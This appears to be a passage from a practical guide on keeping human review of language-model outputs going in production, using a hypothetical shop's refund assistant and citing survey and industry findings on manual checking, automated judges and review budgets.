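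This method can miss the causes of a failure when there are two and each is sufficient. If the outdated page and a badly worded instruction can each produce the wrong answer, an engineer who fixes one, sees no improvement and reverses the change before trying the other may conclude that neither matters. The strategies also come from what a few teams said about themselves, and nobody has compared teams that used them with teams that didn't.

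The timing of results also matters. One participant described colleagues who received bad results late in development and launched anyway, which left the team "stuck with known issues that nobody's ever going to invest in". *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Microsoft teams must get approval from a Deployment Safety Board before they release a feature built on a language model, and again after a significant change such as a new model. The board checks safety and ethics procedures, which doesn't replace reading conversations, but a team can't quietly stop preparing evidence that it needs for its next release.

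### No owner and no protected time

Nahar and colleagues interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and then emailed a survey to 12,878. They received 332 responses, 182 of them on work with language models. Of the people who answered the relevant question, 76.6% reported manual effort in testing, and 36.3% said that teams lacked proper evaluation mechanisms or used them inconsistently. Van der Maden and colleagues misreport both figures, writing that teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% have proper mechanisms. With a response rate below 3%, even the correct figures may not represent Microsoft's developers well, but they suggest that manual checking is common.

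Even when a task is common, it can have no one responsible for it. One Microsoft engineer described opening a dashboard and finding two weeks of data missing. Another team owned the infrastructure, and nobody on her own team fully understood it, so they had to find someone to ask.

Anthropic tried several arrangements and found that evaluation worked best when a dedicated team owned the shared infrastructure, while domain experts and product teams contributed most of the test tasks and ran the evaluations. An organization with two part-time reviewers can't have a dedicated team, but it can name one person to make sure conversations get read, and a deputy for when she is away. She doesn't have to read them herself, but she does need to keep written instructions, because a program that depends on one persuasive enthusiast may end when she leaves. Ten of the practitioners in the 2025 interviews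 had to argue for evaluation inside their organizations, but only six described documenting their methods for others.

Experts' other work can also displace review. Participants told van der Maden and colleagues that specialists were expensive to recruit, and one said that internal testers found evaluation "actually quite boring". The shop's returns specialist has customers who complain if she answers late, but nobody complains if she leaves conversations unread. Four hours of review is a tenth of a 40-hour week, so her manager should reduce her other targets by a tenth. Otherwise, the shop is asking her to review in her spare time.

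Husain and Shankar suggest on hamel.dev that an expert with very little time spend an hour thinking aloud while she reads a handful of traces, so that others can learn what she checks. They also suggest building review into experts' ordinary work. A doctor could correct the facts a system has extracted from a patient's records before the system writes a report. A shop employee who takes over a conversation from the assistant has to read it anyway and could label it with one more click. Neither method gives a failure rate, but both can continue in weeks when no other review happens.

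Review budgets are vulnerable to cuts because, as Anthropic points out, the costs of evaluation are visible at once and the benefits build up later. Suppose the shop pays for eight hours of reviewing a week at $30 an hour, or $240 a week. In the tenth week, an engineer uses the reviewers' notes to fix a fault that had caused 50 wrong refunds a week, averaging $40 each. The shop has spent $2,400 on reviewing and now saves $2,000 every week. A manager who canceled the reviews in week nine would have seen only the cost. One who cancels them in week 11 keeps the weekly savings, so canceling seems to do no harm until a new fault appears and nobody is reading the outputs.

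Husain and Shankar recommend that teams keep a log of the errors reviewers caught, the fixes and the likely harm avoided, and share it every week or month. Their example of a good entry is "we caught 47 issues before users saw them". The shop couldn't write that, because its reviewers read conversations that customers have already had. It could instead record which faults stopped recurring after a fix and the harm they had been causing. The log should also include weeks in which reviewers found nothing new, because otherwise a random sample will look like a waste of time next to a search for complaints.

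### Reference labels that go out of date

A review program can also lose its value while everyone is still working on it. Suppose the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 45. Its 200 reference conversations include 14 in which the assistant refused a request made between day 31 and day 45. Reviewers marked those refusals correct, but they are wrong under the new policy. An automated judge that applies the new policy perfectly will score 93% against the old labels, while one that still applies the old policy will score 100%. Engineers who trust the labels will choose the wrong judge. If they notice the problem, they may stop trusting the labels altogether and have little reason to ask for more.

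The repair is quick if reviewers recorded the policy clause behind each label, because the shop can then search for the 14 conversations instead of rereading all 200.

Labels can also remain correct while the set stops resembling real traffic. If the shop starts selling furniture, customers will ask who pays to collect a sofa, and none of the 200 conversations will cover it. Husain and Shankar advise regular error analysis to find new problems and update the examples. Once everything passes a check, they would run it less often or retire it, starting with the most expensive checks. They make an exception for very damaging failures. In one of their examples, a judge that checks a legal assistant for leaks of confidential information still runs before every release, even though every test example passes.

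Once the set changes, new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Husain and Shankar accept this and suggest tracking long-term progress with product measures such as the number of customers who leave. The shop could also run one unchanged version of the assistant on both sets. If it passes 92% of the old conversations and 85% of the new ones, the new set is harder by about seven points, and managers won't mistake the drop for a decline in service.

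### Scores that continue after the reading stops

One team at Microsoft used an automated judge to score live conversations and displayed the results on a daily chart. Such a chart updates without human review, so if the shop's reviewers stopped in September, its own chart would look much the same in October, with a new point every morning.

Human review can change a score substantially. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher found ambiguous tasks, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. After Anthropic fixed the errors and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. Some of the increase came from the new setup, but nobody could have known from the 42% alone that it was wrong. Anthropic's engineers say they don't take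 scores at face value until someone has examined the test and read some transcripts.

The shop should therefore print the number of conversations people read that week and the date of the latest human label beside the judge's score. It could also have the software hide the score once that label is more than four weeks old, because people ask about a missing score but not about a slightly outdated one.

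Husain and Shankar would mostly do without dashboards, because these leave readers to work out what matters. They are especially critical of composite scores, since everyone can feel pleased when one rises from 3.2 to 3.7 without knowing what improved for users. They prefer a short written account of what changed, the possible causes and the next steps. Because somebody has to write this account, an owner who has no new conversations to describe will find it hard to hide that for long.

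### Replacement by automated judges

Anthropic advises teams to calibrate an LLM judge closely against experts, and says that once the system is robust, it is enough to use human review "only occasionally". This sets no minimum, so a manager could have someone read five conversations a year and claim to be following the advice. Anthropic clearly means more than that, since the same article recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week. But the "only occasionally" sentence is easier to quote in a budget meeting. A robust judge may also need retesting after any change to the assistant, the policy or the customers.

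Teams use language models as judges even though they doubt them. In the survey by Nahar and colleagues, 50.6% of respondents had used language models to evaluate subjective qualities, and only 3.3% had tried it and found it useless. Yet 65.6% agreed that such evaluations were unreliable and often had to be repeated to tell real problems from random ones. Nahar and colleagues also saw teams rely too much on judges, for example to check the syntax of generated code, which a program can test directly. Other teams used the judge for a first pass and had people verify its verdicts.

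Sometimes a model judge replaces human reviewers because people aren't allowed to read the conversations. Microsoft restricts access to commercial customers' conversations, and 24.8% of respondents had used a model to assess private conversations without revealing them to staff. One team kept people involved by showing users the model's rating of an output and asking whether they agreed. The answers may be biased, because users saw the rating first and only some will have replied, but growing disagreement between users and the model would still be a useful warning. Husain and Shankar suggest looking for customers who will share some of their conversations, or working with experts who already have permission to see them.

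The most avoidable mistake is to fund a judge by cutting reviewers' hours, because reviewers are the people who would notice when the judge goes wrong. Husain and Shankar point out that a judge needs labeled examples, as well as weekly maintenance and coordination between developers, product managers and experts. An organization should approve the budgets for the judge and the reviewers together, so that nobody can cut human review without also giving up the judge's figures.

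Academic papers might seem to show this replacement in progress. Mei and colleagues counted papers on long-form text at the main computational linguistics conferences. The figures for one of these, ACL, are typical:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 912 | 869 | 1,602 |
| Papers on long-form text | 289 | 275 | 806 |
| Of these, papers with human evaluation | 192 | 177 | 351 |
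| As a share of long-form papers | 66% | 64% | 44% |
| As a share of all papers | 21% | 20% | 22% |

Researchers kept using human evaluation. The number of long-form papers that used it nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, and their share of all papers hardly changed. The number of long-form papers without it grew much faster, from 98 to 455. These counts are approximate, since about a fifth of the papers that people checked by hand didn't qualify. Long-form papers may also have increased so suddenly because the category took in new kinds of work that never relied on human evaluation.

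Mei and colleagues found automated judges in half of the papers they read by hand, and a fifth of those papers used a judge on qualities that no person had rated. They also report growing use of people to check judges, but the yearly figures are too erratic to call a trend. At the EMNLP conference, people and judges rated the same qualities in 4% of papers in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Researchers can leave human evaluation out of a paper, but a paper reports a single study, not a weekly program that could lapse.

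### When reading less is the right decision

Some review programs should shrink as the systems they cover mature. hamel.dev's *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) suggests reviewing at least 100 fresh traces every two to four weeks, with 10 to 20 unusual ones each week in between. New systems need weekly analysis until their failure patterns stabilize, a term the guide doesn't define. Mature systems might need it only monthly, unless usage changes.

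A reduction differs from a lapse in that someone decides on it, knows what the organization will no longer be able to see, and can reverse it. Before the shop moves from weekly to monthly reading, it could require the following:

- The assistant, the policy and the mix of customers have not changed for two months.
- The failure rate is acceptable, and the shop has measured it well enough to know. If reviewers found 19 failures in 960 random conversations over eight weeks, the rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of 1.3% to 3.1%.
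- Recent reviews have revealed no new kind of failure, and the reviewers still catch seeded ones.
- Code checks every conversation for the failures that would do the most harm.
- The owner has written down which events will bring back weekly reading.

The shop should then weigh the time saved by reading less often against the harm from finding faults later. Reading 120 conversations every four weeks instead of every week saves 24 hours of work in that period. Suppose a new fault affects 10% of conversations, or 500 a week. Weekly reading would almost certainly turn up examples within days, but with monthly reading the fault could affect 2,000 customers before a reviewer saw it. The saving may be worth it if the fault is a repeated question, but if it is a wrong refund of $40, the extra three weeks could cost $60,000.

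Stopping review completely can also be right. The shop might retire the assistant or find that code can check everything it cares about. It may also find that no review result would change what it does, perhaps because the engineers have moved to another project. In that case, the honest choice is to end the reviews and tell whoever relies on the assistant that nobody is checking it.

### A minimum program for the refund assistant

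Husain and Shankar's minimum setup has one expert spend 30 minutes reviewing 20 to 50 outputs whenever the team makes a significant change. That allows 36 to 90 seconds per output, much less than the four minutes a refund conversation takes. The review happens only when the team changes the product, so it would also miss problems that arise when customers start asking for something new.

The following program is small enough to continue through a busy month. It is a proposal that nobody has tested.

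| Element | For the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Named owner | The customer support manager, with a named deputy |
| Weekly count | 30 random conversations, with the number actually read reported every Friday, even if it is zero |
| Decision | One written decision after each review, with a name and a date |
| Renewal or closure | March 31, when the director who pays for the program renews it, changes its size or ends it |

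Reading thirty conversations a week takes two hours, and discussing them takes another half hour. The reviewers' other five and a half hours can go to audits, relabeling and the judge. If a crisis takes up those hours, the reading and discussion can continue. Four weeks of reading covers 120 conversations, which gives a margin of error of about four points.

The shop should decide how to respond to some results before it sees them, so that nobody has to wonder what a bad score means. For example, five or more failures in a week could require the reviewers to read another 90 conversations at once. If the true failure rate stayed at 5%, this rule would cause fewer than one false alarm a year on average. If the rate jumped to 15%, the rule would have a 48% chance of triggering in the first week and an 86% chance of triggering within three weeks. A single confirmed leak of a customer's address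 could require the engineers to switch off the assistant's access to addresses until they find the cause.

In an ordinary week, the record might be a few lines long. For example, the reviewers read 30 conversations and found two failures, both quoting a 14-day return period. Both traces showed an outdated policy page. An engineer will delete the page by Wednesday and rerun each conversation ten times. "No change" is also acceptable if the owner gives a reason, such as a fault too rare to justify a week of engineering. If the owner writes "no change" every week for two months, the director should ask whether the reviewers are looking at the wrong things or the engineers have no time to act.

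Missing the weekly target also needs a consequence. If reviewers read fewer than 30 conversations two weeks in a row, the owner must either find more reviewer hours or openly lower the target. Reading 20 conversations a week is more useful than keeping a target of 30 that everyone ignores.

The renewal date works only if people notice when it is missed. If the program just continues or stops after that date, nobody has decided whether to keep it. The date should therefore be in both the director's and the owner's calendars. If nobody has renewed the program by March 31, the software should replace the failure rate and the judge's score in every report with "not reviewed".
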